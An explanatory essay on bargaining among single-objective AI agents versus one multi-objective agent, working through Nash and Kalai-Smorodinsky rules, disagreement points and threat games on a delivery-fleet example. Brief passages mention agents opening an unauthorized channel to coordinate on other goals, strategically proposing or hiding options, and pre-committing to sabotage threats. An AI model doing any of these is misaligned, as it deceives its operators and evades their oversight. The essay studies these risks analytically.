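# Bargaining between single-objective agents compared with one multi-objective agent

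## The two designs and how to compare them

Multi-objective decision-making is the study of choices that have to serve several goals at once. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir operator who wants to generate electricity, water the farms downstream and keep the lake from flooding. Storing water for the farms raises the risk of a flood.

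An engineer who gives such a job to an AI system can choose between two broad designs. One is a multi-objective agent, which takes all the goals into account when it acts. The other is a group of objective-specific agents, each rewarded for only one goal, together with a procedure for deciding what the system does, such as a negotiation, an auction, or an argument before a judge.

People often use the second design, as when unions bargain with employers, departments fight over a budget, or lawyers each argue for one side. It is less obvious that software should work this way. Unlike two groups of people, two reward functions can be merged in a line of code, so the case for keeping them separate has to rest on something the merged agent does worse.

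### Objectives, policies and a delivery fleet

An objective is one measurable goal, such as speed or energy saved, with its own reward or utility to score it. A policy is a rule that gives an action (or a set of probabilities over actions) for every situation the agent can meet. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, the value of a policy is the total reward it can expect:

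V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) reduces the weight of later rewards. With several objectives, each r is a list with one reward per objective, so V is a list too. Single numbers can always be ranked, but if one policy is faster and another is more economical, we can't tell from the two lists alone which is better.

The feasible set contains every combination of scores that some policy can achieve. One combination dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible combinations that no other feasible combination dominates, so moving from one point on it to another that raises one score must lower at least one other score.

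Suppose a delivery fleet has two objectives, speed x and energy saved y, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and every point with y ≤ 1 − x² is available. The frontier is then the curve y = 1 − x², which runs from (0, 1), where the vans drive slowest and save the most energy, to (1, 0), where they drive fastest. The curve bows outward, so equal increases in speed sacrifice more energy savings as the vans get faster. Going from x = 0 to 0.1 reduces y by 0.01, while going from 0.9 to 1 reduces it by 0.19.

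The formula is invented, but its shape is realistic. In *Energy- and Time-Efficient Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Planning Using Augmented DAG Search*, Akbari, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2026) simulated twenty vehicles crossing one intersection and varied the weight their planner gave to time versus energy. Compared with an energy-only setting, a mixed setting cut the mean crossing time by 16% and used 6.7% more energy. The time-only setting cut it by 17.5% and used 39.5% more energy. The last 1.5 percentage points of time savings therefore required nearly five times as much extra energy as the first 16.

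To pick one point on the frontier, a single agent must combine several scores into one number to maximize. This is called scalarization, and it is linear when the number is a weighted sum of the scores. With equal weights, the fleet maximizes x + y, which along the frontier equals x + 1 − x². The slope of that expression, 1 − 2x, is zero at x = 0.5, so the fleet picks (0.5, 0.75).

But weights are hard to set. Doubling the weight on energy moves the fleet to (0.25, 0.9375), which raises energy saved by a quarter and halves speed. Doubling the weight on speed moves it to (1, 0), where no energy is saved. Units matter just as much. If energy saved is measured from 0 to 100 and speed from 0 to 1, "equal" weights nearly stop the fleet, at x = 0.005. In their essay *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert make the AI-safety case for multi-objective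 agents and list this calibration of scales among the approach's unsolved problems. Hayes and colleagues object to the usual workaround, in which engineers guess a reward, watch what the agent does and adjust. The engineers see only the few compromises they happen to try, and they make tradeoffs that someone else should make (a government, in the reservoir's case).

A well-built multi-objective agent avoids some of this. Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, trained one agent to drive a simulated truck on a three-lane highway. They priced safety, energy and the driver's time in money, so that all three had the same unit, and gave the agent the weights as an input, so that an operator can shift the balance without retraining. Weighted sums can also reach every point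 on the frontier when the feasible set is convex, meaning that it has no dents, an earlier result that *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on. The fleet's set is convex, and raising the weight on speed from zero to twice the weight on energy traces the whole curve. However, the weighted sum gives no reason to choose one point on the curve over another.

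Bargaining theorists look for that reason in an additional input, the disagreement point, which is the set of scores the parties get if they reach no agreement. For the fleet, it might be the scores of an outdated timetable that is both slow and wasteful, (0, 0). Garrido-Merchán's *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, defines a bargaining problem as a feasible set plus a disagreement point, which a designer must specify but "usually leaves implicit". The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are the best-known ways to choose a single compromise from these two inputs. Garrido-Merchán interprets both as scalarizations with a reference point, which suggests that the two designs differ less than they seem to.

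### Bargaining, arbitration and advocacy

"Several agents with one objective each" covers three arrangements, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

In a bargain, the parties agree on a joint policy before anyone carries it out. The fleet's speed agent and energy agent, for example, would agree on a timetable. In both *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) and *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), parties with different priorities, and perhaps different beliefs about the world, choose a policy for one agent to follow, rather than continuing to interact as separate players. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025) gives a more concrete example. Two language-model agents negotiate over 60 MHz of radio bandwidth, one for broadband traffic that tolerates delays of up to 50 milliseconds and the other for urgent traffic that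 tolerates only 10. Each tests proposals on a simulation of the network, and they take turns for a fixed number of rounds, looking for a split that both score above an acceptance threshold.

In the second arrangement, the agents share one body, and an arbitrator chooses its actions without needing the agents to agree. At each step, every agent proposes an action and the arbitrator, which is a rule or component, turns the proposals into one action. The fleet's two agents would compete for control of the accelerator. In *Auction-Based Scheduling*, Avni, Mallik and Sadhukhan (2023) give two policies budgets that add up to 1 and have them bid for each move. The higher bidder acts and pays its bid to the other, so a policy that keeps losing builds up its budget and can eventually win a move. Other arbitrators add up scores from separate learners. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows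 that if each advisor scores an action as though its own preferred plan will follow, the total is too high whenever the advisors disagree, and the combined agent can end up walking into a wall indefinitely.

Advocates argue before a judge, who makes the decision; they don't settle with each other or act themselves. The fleet's agents would each send a report to a dispatcher, who sets the timetable. An advocate is rewarded when the judge decides for its side, whether or not that side is right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for instance, two AI debaters receive opposing statements and argue for three rounds before a judge, under instructions never to concede. The human counterpart is a court where rival lawyers argue the case, rather than one where the judge directs the inquiry. Whether this arrangement works depends on what the judge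 learns, whereas a bargain needs a disagreement point and an auction needs budgets or penalties.

The literature often conflates these with each other and with the single agent. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) describes a "negotiation-driven" method that treats each human preference as an independent agent in a cooperative game, but the negotiation happens during the training of a language model, and the result is one multi-objective agent. A reader of the essay by Smith and colleagues asked whether a multi-objective agent is just a single-objective agent with a complicated objective. If V is the list of scores and S the scalarization, is the agent not simply maximizing S(V)? That seems right for a fixed S, although Hayes and colleagues point out that a non-linear S may not break down into rewards that add up step by step. The reader's own answer was that a person can still inspect V, and can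 change S while the system runs. Both are advantages for oversight, and neither concerns which compromise the system reaches.

### What "better" could mean

Suppose the single agent settles on (0.5, 0.75) and a pair of objective-specific agents settles on the frontier point where the two scores are equal, about (0.618, 0.618). If the test is doing at least as well on every objective, neither design did better, because each leads on one. The same is true of any two points on the frontier, since neither can dominate the other. So if several agents beat one on every objective, the single agent must have stopped short of the frontier, at (0.4, 0.6) for example, and the result is about learning or search and has little to do with compromise. Evidence for such a result has to include the separate scores of both designs on the same task, because in a total, a gain on one objective can offset a loss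 on another.

A designer who wants the highest sum will prefer the single agent's point (1.25 against about 1.236), while one who cares most about the worst-served objective will prefer the other (0.618 against 0.5). Neither comparison means much until the designer's goal is stated. For this reason, Hayes and colleagues recommend judging methods by the user's own utility. They distrust the popular hypervolume measure, which is the size of the region of score combinations that a set of solutions dominates, because one extra solution at the far end of the frontier can raise it a great deal even if no user would choose that solution.

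The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of measure. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) compares the two designs directly. A simulated robot feeds eight wandering cats, each of which disappears after a while, and the score is the number of cats fed minus the number missed. In one design, each cat has its own policy, which bids for control of the robot. In the other, a single policy learns from the summed reward with the same amount of experience. The plain single policy scored −51.6, and weighting its rewards by urgency raised the score to 51.8. The auction scored 72.5 when all bidders paid their bids and 49.4 when only the winner paid. One auction therefore beat the best single policy and the other roughly tied with it, but both beat the plain single policy by more than 100 points.

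Shabadi and Mallik also noticed that the auction seemed to serve all the objectives fairly, while single policies concentrated on a few. They leave open whether this holds in general. Answering that would require measuring the score of the worst-served objective in many tasks. They acknowledge that the auction may send the robot after one urgent cat in a far corner when it would have earned more reward by going after a group of less urgent ones.

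The standard for advocates is whether they leave the judge better informed, not just whether they persuade it. Testing this requires cases in which the experimenter knows the right answer, or at least which facts bear on it. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which puts AI advocates in front of AI judges in legal disputes, separates two ways an advocate can succeed. The advocate may raise a point the judge would have missed, which plausibly improves the decision, or it may present familiar points more convincingly, which sways the judge without giving it new information. The kind of judge also matters, since the three-round debate study found that debate helped human judges correct themselves but did not help weaker AI models. Good results with people are therefore weak evidence about a system with an AI judge.

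Robustness to a wrongly specified goal requires a separate test, which corrupts one objective on purpose and measures the damage under each design. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) argues for dividing the work because human organizations never assume their members share the organization's goals and rely on separated duties instead. Across 474 small projects, its system gave different agents access to different information. The agent that checked documents against their sources classified 52% of the documents as fabricated and sent them back for revision. This shows the checker doing its job, but showing that the division helped would require a comparison with a single agent given the same task and computing budget.

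Smith and colleagues make the parallel case for one agent with many objectives, where each objective limits the harm that pursuing the others can do. The separation between agents can also break down. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) describes agents that found an unauthorized channel, began to coordinate and turned toward objectives other than their assigned tasks.

The two designs can also be compared by how much computing, messaging, training and engineers' time they need. Avni and colleagues argue for separate policies largely because they save engineers' time, since different vendors can build them separately and a change to one objective doesn't require changing the other policy. In the cat-feeding task, Shabadi and Mallik could go from eight cats to fourteen by adding copies of the same policy without retraining, but only because all the objectives were of the same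 kind. An agent like the truck driver of Pathare and colleagues adapts to new priorities just as easily, because the weights are an input, but it would need more training to handle an objective it had never seen.

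## How the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules choose a compromise

A feasible set and a disagreement point still leave a curve of possible agreements. To choose among them, bargaining theorists list axioms, which are properties that any reasonable compromise should have, and prove that only one rule satisfies them all. Nash did this in 1950 with four axioms. In 1975, Kalai and Smorodinsky changed one of them and arrived at a different rule. For the delivery fleet, the two parties are the speed agent and the energy agent, and both get zero if they fail to agree.

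### Nash's axioms

John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) deals with two parties and a convex feasible set in which at least one point is better for both than disagreement. Its axioms are:

- Pareto optimality: the compromise lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if swapping the parties would leave the feasible set and the disagreement point unchanged, both parties get the same score.
- Invariance to rescaling: changing the zero or the unit of one party's score changes only the numbers that describe the compromise, and the parties still carry out the same policy.
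- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the compromise is still available, it remains the compromise.

Only one rule satisfies all four. It picks the point with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point. For the fleet, that means maximizing x(1 − x²). The slope of this expression, 1 − 3x², is zero at x = 1/√3, so the Nash solution is about (0.577, 0.667). At that point, a 1% increase in speed would reduce the energy saved by 1%. Anywhere else on the curve, one party could gain a larger percentage than the other would lose.

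The fleet example shows how the proof works. Dividing speed by 0.577 and energy saved by 0.667 moves the Nash solution to (1, 1). In these units, the frontier touches the straight line x + y = 2 at (1, 1) and lies below it everywhere else. If every point on or below that line were available, the set would be symmetric, and the first two axioms would force the answer (1, 1). The real fleet has fewer options but still includes (1, 1), so independence keeps it as the answer. Invariance then lets us convert the answer back to the original units. The same steps work for any convex feasible set, because a convex set cannot cross the line that touches the product curve at the Nash solution.

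### Kalai and Smorodinsky's replacement

Critics attack the independence axiom because it prevents the compromise from depending on how well each party could have done, which many people would count as relevant. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leaves exactly one rule. Binois, Picheny and colleagues (2019), in *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization*, list these as three of Nash's axioms and restricted monotonicity. Restricted monotonicity requires that if new options appear while each party's best possible score stays the same, neither party ends up with less.

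The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule uses the ideal point, which gives the best score each party could get if the other received only its disagreement score. The rule chooses the point where a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point meets the frontier, so each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. The fleet's ideal point is (1, 1), and solving x = 1 − x² gives a compromise of about (0.618, 0.618).

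This proof goes from a smaller set to a larger one, the reverse of Nash's. It starts with the four-sided figure with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.618, 0.618) and (0, 1). The figure is symmetric, so its compromise must be (0.618, 0.618). The fleet's full set contains this figure and has the same ideal point, so by monotonicity neither party can get less than 0.618 in the full set. The only feasible point that gives both parties at least that much is (0.618, 0.618), so it is also the compromise for the full set. For other problems, the first step is to rescale the scores so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1).

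### Removing and adding options

Suppose the operator forbids speeds above 0.8. Both rules had already chosen lower speeds. The Nash solution stays at (0.577, 0.667), as independence requires. But the ideal point moves to (0.8, 1), which shifts the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to about (0.554, 0.693), where each party gets 69% of its maximum. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the ban therefore slows the fleet even though its speed was already within the limit.

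Slowing the fleet after the ban makes sense if you judge a compromise by how much each side concedes. Before the ban, both agents accepted 62% of their maximum. If the speed agent kept 0.618 after the ban, it would have 77% of its new maximum, while the energy agent would still have 62%.

A stricter limit of 0.5 separates the rules further. The Nash solution is at the limit, (0.5, 0.75), while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is well inside it, at about (0.414, 0.828). So a designer who uses the Nash rule can delete extreme policies, for safety or to shorten a search, without changing the compromise, unless the compromise itself is deleted. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, deletions change the compromise whenever they lower any agent's best score. An agent that helps define the options could exploit this by proposing extreme policies that it never expects anyone to adopt.

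The Nash rule has its own problem when options are added. Imagine new vans that save 0.49 even at full speed. By alternating between timetables, the fleet can also reach every point on the straight line from (0.3, 0.91) to (1, 0.49). Every speed above 0.3 now saves more energy than before, and lower speeds save the same amount. Yet the Nash solution moves to about (0.908, 0.545), reducing energy saved from 0.667 to 0.545. This happens because going faster now sacrifices so little energy saving that the product is largest at a much higher speed. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (0.681, 0.681), which improves both speed and energy saved.

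An operator who mainly wants a high total may prefer the Nash result, since its two scores add up to 1.453, compared with 1.363 for the Kalai-Smorodinsky result. But an energy agent that could foresee the Nash result would have a reason to oppose the new vans or hide their existence, even though the vans make its own goal easier to reach at almost every speed.

### Units and the egalitarian rule

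Equal weights nearly stopped the fleet when energy was measured from 0 to 100, but the choice of scale doesn't affect either bargaining rule. Under the Nash rule, multiplying every energy score by 100 multiplies every product of gains by 100, so the same point still has the largest product. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule uses each party's gain as a fraction of its largest possible gain, and rescaling the scores doesn't change that fraction.

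The egalitarian rule, by contrast, gives both parties the same absolute gain. For the fleet, it chooses the same point as Kalai-Smorodinsky, (0.618, 0.618), but only because both scales run from 0 to 1. Banning speeds above 0.8 doesn't change its choice, since that point is still available, and both parties gain more when the new vans arrive. If energy is measured from 0 to 100, however, equal gains require a speed of 0.995, which saves hardly any energy.

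The table gives every result on the original scales, with the equal-weight sum for comparison.

| Rule | Original fleet | Speeds above 0.8 forbidden | New vans | Energy scored from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0.577, 0.667) | (0.577, 0.667) | (0.908, 0.545) | (0.577, 0.667) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (0.618, 0.618) | (0.554, 0.693) | (0.681, 0.681) | (0.618, 0.618) |
| Egalitarian | (0.618, 0.618) | (0.618, 0.618) | (0.681, 0.681) | (0.995, 0.010) |
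| Equal-weight sum | (0.5, 0.75) | (0.5, 0.75) | (1, 0.49) | (0.005, 1.000) |

Each of the three rules gives up an axiom that sounds reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) reaches the same conclusion about close relatives of these rules, and compares the situation to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about the limits of voting systems. According to the entry, the axioms are useful mainly because they show which value judgments a person makes by choosing a rule.

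Changing the zero or the unit of a scale doesn't affect the compromise either rule chooses, but changing the scale's curvature can. If an engineer scores energy by the square root of the amount saved, both rules instead choose a speed of 0.707 and an energy saving of 0.5 on the old scale. Binois and colleagues show the same effect on a standard test problem, where taking the logarithm of one objective changed the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. They warn that players could rescale objectives this way on purpose, and that engineers could do it by accident when they compare objectives of different kinds.

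As a remedy, Binois and colleagues replace scores with ranks. Each option's score on an objective becomes the share of all options that it equals or beats, and the rule then maximizes the smaller of the two shares. Stretching a scale cannot change the ranks, but, as Binois and colleagues acknowledge, the result depends on which options are listed. The rule picks (0.5, 0.75) if the fleet's planner lists frontier timetables at equal steps of speed, and (0.707, 0.5) if the planner lists them at equal steps of energy saved.

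Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, raise a deeper objection to invariance. If rescaling one party's utility can't affect which outcome is chosen, the parties' utilities are being treated as impossible to compare. Yet we usually have to compare how well off the parties are to call an outcome unfair. They argue that the property that makes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules independent of arbitrary units therefore also makes them poor measures of fairness. The egalitarian rule does compare the parties, so someone must first put their scores on a common scale.

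### Three or more parties

The Nash rule extends to any number of parties by maximizing the product of all their gains. If the fleet gets a third objective, quietness z, and every combination with x² + y + z ≤ 1 is available, the Nash solution is about (0.447, 0.4, 0.4). Giving each objective an equal fraction of its maximum yields about 0.414 for each.

If quietness is fixed at its Nash score and the other two agents bargain again over what remains, they reach the same speed and energy saving as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this property of the Nash rule reapplication stability. After a Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement, a second round with quietness fixed at 0.414 would instead raise speed to 0.473 and cut energy saved to 0.362. However, the Nash rule lacks population monotonicity, so the arrival of a new party can make some existing parties better off and others worse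 off.

The Nash solution also depends on how a designer divides the goals among agents. If two agents are rewarded for speed and one for energy, the product becomes x²y and the solution moves from (0.577, 0.667) to (0.707, 0.5). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution stays at (0.618, 0.618), because duplicating an agent does not change the equal fractions. A designer who uses the Nash rule therefore has to justify the number of agents as well as their rewards.

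Equal fractions can be wasteful. Suppose the third objective is accurate loading, which can reach 1 whatever the timetable. Strict equality would hold it down to 0.618 without improving the other objectives. The line to the ideal point can also run into a gap when the feasible set has dents or consists of a few separate options. In *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization*, Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021) address both problems with the efficient maximin solution, which Hougaard and Tvede proposed in 2003. This solution is the point on the Pareto frontier where the smallest fraction is as large as possible. For the fleet with accurate loading, that is (0.618, 0.618, 1).

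The three authors say the rule has no axiomatic basis for three or more objectives, meaning that the original uniqueness result covers only two parties. They still recommend it because, with ten objectives, a few hundred test runs cannot map the frontier, and a person could not do much with such a map anyway. The rule avoids both problems by returning one balanced point.

Chen and Hooker describe a case in which the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, leaves everyone at the disagreement point. If one party can gain only when the others gain nothing, the only fraction they can all receive is zero. The Nash rule can't choose between the options either, because the product of the gains is zero for all of them. This case arises only when the feasible set is not convex. If the parties can alternate between policies, each can get at least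 1/n of its largest gain, where n is the number of parties. A milder version of the problem can still occur in convex sets, where one objective that is very hard to improve can limit the gains on all the others.

### Alternating offers and patience

Axioms describe the agreement but not how the parties reach it. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) derived a solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation. The best-known model of this kind is Ariel Rubinstein's from 1982. One party proposes an agreement, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second party refuses, it makes the next proposal, and the two keep alternating without a time limit. Each round of delay multiplies the value of an agreement by a factor δ below 1. With δ = 0.9, waiting one round reduces the value by a tenth.

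Each party knows the other's scores and patience, and neither makes threats that it would not carry out. Under these assumptions, the proposer offers exactly what the other side could get by refusing and waiting. Let the speed agent always propose speed a, and the energy agent always propose speed b. The offers then satisfy two equations:

1 − a² = δ(1 − b²)

b = δa

Under the first equation, the energy agent is indifferent between accepting and waiting, and under the second, the speed agent is. Solving them gives a² = 1/(1 + δ + δ²). When δ is 0.5 and the speed agent goes first, the parties agree at once on (0.756, 0.429), so going first is a large advantage. At δ = 0.9 the agreement is (0.607, 0.631), and at δ = 0.99 it is (0.580, 0.663). As δ approaches 1, a² approaches 1/3, its value at the Nash solution.

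The product appears because the two equations together imply that the speed agent's offer and the energy agent's offer have the same product of scores. These offers lie on either side of the Nash solution. As the agents lose less by waiting, the offers move toward each other along the frontier and converge on the point with the largest product.

Unequal patience changes the agreement. If the energy agent loses twice as much per round of delay as the speed agent, and both losses become very small, the agreement approaches (0.707, 0.5). If the speed agent loses twice as much, the agreement approaches (0.447, 0.8). These points maximize x²y and xy² respectively, so patience works like a weight. A designer of AI agents can set this weight without noticing. When negotiation takes up time that the agents could spend earning reward, the discount γ in each agent's reward acts as its patience, so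 training two agents with different values of γ also gives them different bargaining power.

Real protocols may break the model's assumptions too. In the 6G tutorial, the two agents negotiating over radio bandwidth took turns for a fixed number of rounds. If agents lose little by waiting and both know which round is the last, a rational agent making the final proposal can hold out for almost everything. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is less closely tied to any negotiating process. Chen and Hooker suggest that parties who try to keep their relative concessions small might reach the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution over repeated rounds, under suitable conditions.

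### Good tradeoffs and stable ones

For the original fleet, the choice between the rules hardly matters. The Nash solution's total score (1.244) and its score on the worst-served objective (0.577) both fall between those of the equal-weight sum and Kalai-Smorodinsky. It is harder to say whether an outcome deserves respect because bargainers would agree to it.

Stability alone is a poor reason to choose a compromise. The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied a population whose members meet in pairs and claim one third, one half or two thirds of a good. Both get what they claimed if the claims add up to no more than the whole good, and otherwise both get nothing. Strategies that earn more become more common. When the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeated the simulation from 200 random starting points, most populations ended up with everyone claiming half. But a population split evenly between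 claims of one third and two thirds can also be stable. Everyone in it averages one third, and a newcomer who claimed half would average only a quarter. Yet every member would be better off if they all claimed half.

Some psychologists nevertheless treat hypothetical bargains as central to ethics. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues describe morality in terms of what idealized bargainers would agree to, citing Nash. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems approximate such agreements too.

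Malter and Metcalfe tested the idea directly in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, a 2026 commentary on the first of these works. They asked people to judge two "rational" scenarios. More than 80% called the outcome immoral in one, and a plurality did in the other. It is uncertain how far this counts against the Nash bargaining rule, because the commentary's abstract uses three different terms. Its stated aim is to question Nash's bargaining solutions, but it then refers to Nash equilibria and reports the result for a "Nash Pareto-optimal outcome".

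Neither a Nash equilibrium nor a Pareto optimal outcome is necessarily the Nash bargaining solution. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone, and it can be bad for everyone. In an example by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, two soldiers must each decide whether to stay at their mortar or flee. Each scores 2 if both stay and 1 if both flee, while a soldier who flees alone scores 3 and leaves the other with 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to flee. If both would also flee without an agreement, the Nash bargaining solution is for both to stay. Every point on the frontier is Pareto optimal, including very lopsided ones. The 80% figure therefore shows that people can condemn an outcome that theorists call rational and efficient, but not that they object to maximizing the product of gains.

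Other experiments suggest that people often accept bargaining power as a reason to favor one party. Le Pargneux and Cushman (2024) found that moral judgments shift in favor of the more powerful party, and that people hold weaker parties to stricter standards. *Hard bargains and even splits*, which covers several cultures, reports that people favor the party with more bargaining power in negotiations, but the disadvantaged party in other situations.

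Even if everyone approved of such bargains, the parties' starting positions might still be unfair. Chen and Hooker point out that rational bargaining from an unfair fallback can end in an unfair agreement. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, similarly point out that what people would agree to, given their alternatives, does not settle whether the existing distribution of resources and power is just. They add that if a procedure seems fair to people, they often accept outcomes they would otherwise reject.

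When the agents represent different groups, such as residents who want quiet streets and customers who want fast delivery, it matters that the compromise is fair and that both groups can accept the procedure. If both agents represent goals of the same operator, nobody is wronged when the compromise favors speed over saving energy. Requiring symmetry then means guessing that the two goals matter equally, and Binois and colleagues say that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is of no use when that guess is wrong.

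## How the disagreement point changes the outcome

So far, both agents in the fleet have scored zero whenever they failed to agree. An agent's score at the disagreement point is its fallback. Changing the fallbacks can change the compromise much more than switching from the Nash rule to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

### Why both rules need a fallback

Both rules measure gains from a disagreement point. Suppose an engineer multiplies the raw scores instead, and a colleague relabels the speed scale to run from 1 to 2 rather than from 0 to 1. The vans haven't changed, but the point with the largest product moves from (0.577, 0.667) to (0.333, 0.889), measured on the old scale. Using gains prevents this, because relabeling shifts the disagreement point's speed score by the same amount as every other speed score. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also requires a disagreement point because its line to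 the ideal point starts there.

People and firms that bargain usually already have a fallback. A union that can't agree with an employer may strike, and litigants who can't settle go to trial. Games with fixed rules also have one. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains agents to play Deal or No Deal, in which two players take turns proposing how to split books, hats and basketballs. The Nash product there multiplies the players' gains over what each would get without a deal.

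An agent that represents only speed in a van fleet has no outside option. If it and the fleet's other agent fail to agree, the vans still have to do something, and the designer's code for that case determines what they do.

### How far the compromise moves

Suppose the speed agent can secure a speed of 0.3 without a deal, while the energy agent's fallback stays at zero. The Nash rule now maximizes (x − 0.3)(1 − x²). The slope of this expression, 1 + 0.6x − 3x², is zero at about x = 0.686, so the compromise moves from (0.577, 0.667) to about (0.686, 0.529). It shifts toward speed because only speed above 0.3 now counts as a gain, which makes any small increase in speed a larger percentage gain for the speed agent than before.

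Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the ideal point moves as well, because the most energy the fleet can save at a speed of 0.3 is 0.91. The solution moves from (0.618, 0.618) to about (0.696, 0.515), where the line from (0.3, 0) to (1, 0.91) meets the frontier. Under both rules, the speed agent does better without offering anything.

The speed agent can also do better by making disagreement worse for the energy agent. If the vans would waste enough fuel without a deal to reduce the energy agent's fallback to −0.5, the Nash solution moves to about (0.707, 0.5). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (0.686, 0.529), assuming that speed cannot exceed 1.

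The Nash solution stays at (0.577, 0.667) if the disagreement point moves along the straight line between (0, 0) and that solution, for example to (0.289, 0.333). The outcome depends on how much one agent's fallback changes relative to the other's. Starting from (0, 0), the speed agent therefore gains even from a threat that would hurt both agents, as long as it would hurt the energy agent more than about 1.15 times as much as the speed agent.

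### Nash's game of threats

Nash built such threats into the theory in 1953. In the game, as *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) describes it, each player first chooses a threat. Once both know the threats, each demands a score. If some joint policy gives both players what they demand, they carry it out, and otherwise they carry out their threats.

In this game, any pair of demands exactly on the frontier is stable, because asking for more triggers the threats and asking for less gives up some gain. To select one pair, Nash blurred the edge of the feasible set, so that slightly excessive demands still succeed with some probability. The pair that maximizes the product of the two gains and this probability is an equilibrium, because neither player can improve its expected gain by changing only its own demand. As the blurred region shrinks, this pair approaches the Nash solution, with gains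 measured from the threats.

Suppose each of the fleet's agents can threaten sabotage that would cost its rival 0.5 and itself 0.1 if the talks failed. Starting from fallbacks of zero, the Nash solutions are:

| | Energy agent makes no threat | Energy agent threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Speed agent makes no threat | (0.577, 0.667) | (0.461, 0.787) |
| Speed agent threatens | (0.675, 0.545) | (0.557, 0.690) |

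Each agent gets a higher score by threatening, whatever the other does, so both threaten. They reach nearly the same agreement as they would have without threats, but if the talks break down, the fleet now gets (−0.6, −0.6) instead of (0, 0). In Nash's model, talks never break down because both players know all the scores, but they can break down when agents misjudge each other.

The arithmetic is simpler when the players can transfer score to each other. *Hodge theoretic reward allocation for generalized cooperative games on graphs* (2021) describes how Kohlberg and Neyman extended Nash's solution to many players. They measure a side's threat power by the largest lead it can guarantee over the other side. With two players, each gets half the total plus half its threat power, which is negative for the weaker player. If the total is 10 and one player can guarantee a lead of 4, the split is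 7 to 3. A threat that would lower its maker's score by 1 and the rival's by 5 is therefore worth as much to the maker as an improvement of 4 in its fallback.

All of this assumes that players must carry out their threats, whereas Rubinstein's alternating-offers model excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out. Software can make such threats believable, because a program that starts the sabotage automatically gives the player no chance to reconsider.

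### Candidate fallbacks

Philosophers face the same problem with moral uncertainty, where a person doesn't know which moral theory is right and gives each one a credence, meaning a probability of being correct. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) let the theories bargain over what the person should do. They point out that this bargaining is only a metaphor, so there may be no fact about what would happen without an agreement. They suggest fallbacks including doing nothing, following a theory picked at random (a "random dictator"), and each theory's worst case. The table applies these fallbacks to the fleet, along with the current policy and the result of each agent acting on its own.

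| Fallback | Disagreement point | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| A current policy that favors speed | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.925, 0.145) | (0.925, 0.145) |
| Random dictator | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.608, 0.631) | (0.608, 0.630) |
| Worst case on the frontier | (0, 0) | (0.577, 0.667) | (0.618, 0.618) |
| Separate play, with the speed agent controlling three quarters of the vans | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.809, 0.345) | (0.809, 0.345) |

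For a given fallback, switching rules changes the speed by at most 0.041. Switching fallbacks takes it from 0 to 0.925.

Doing nothing favors the energy agent when it is the disagreement point, because parked vans use the least energy possible. No timetable can improve on that for the energy agent, so both rules leave the vans parked. Doing nothing works as a disagreement point only when it is bad for every objective.

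If the current policy is the disagreement point, no objective can end up worse off than it is today, which makes an agreement easy to accept. For the same reason, it protects whichever objective already does well. An operator who wants to correct a fleet that drives too fast would be disappointed by a move from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.925, 0.145). Once an agreement on the frontier becomes the current policy, later bargaining cannot change it unless the options change.

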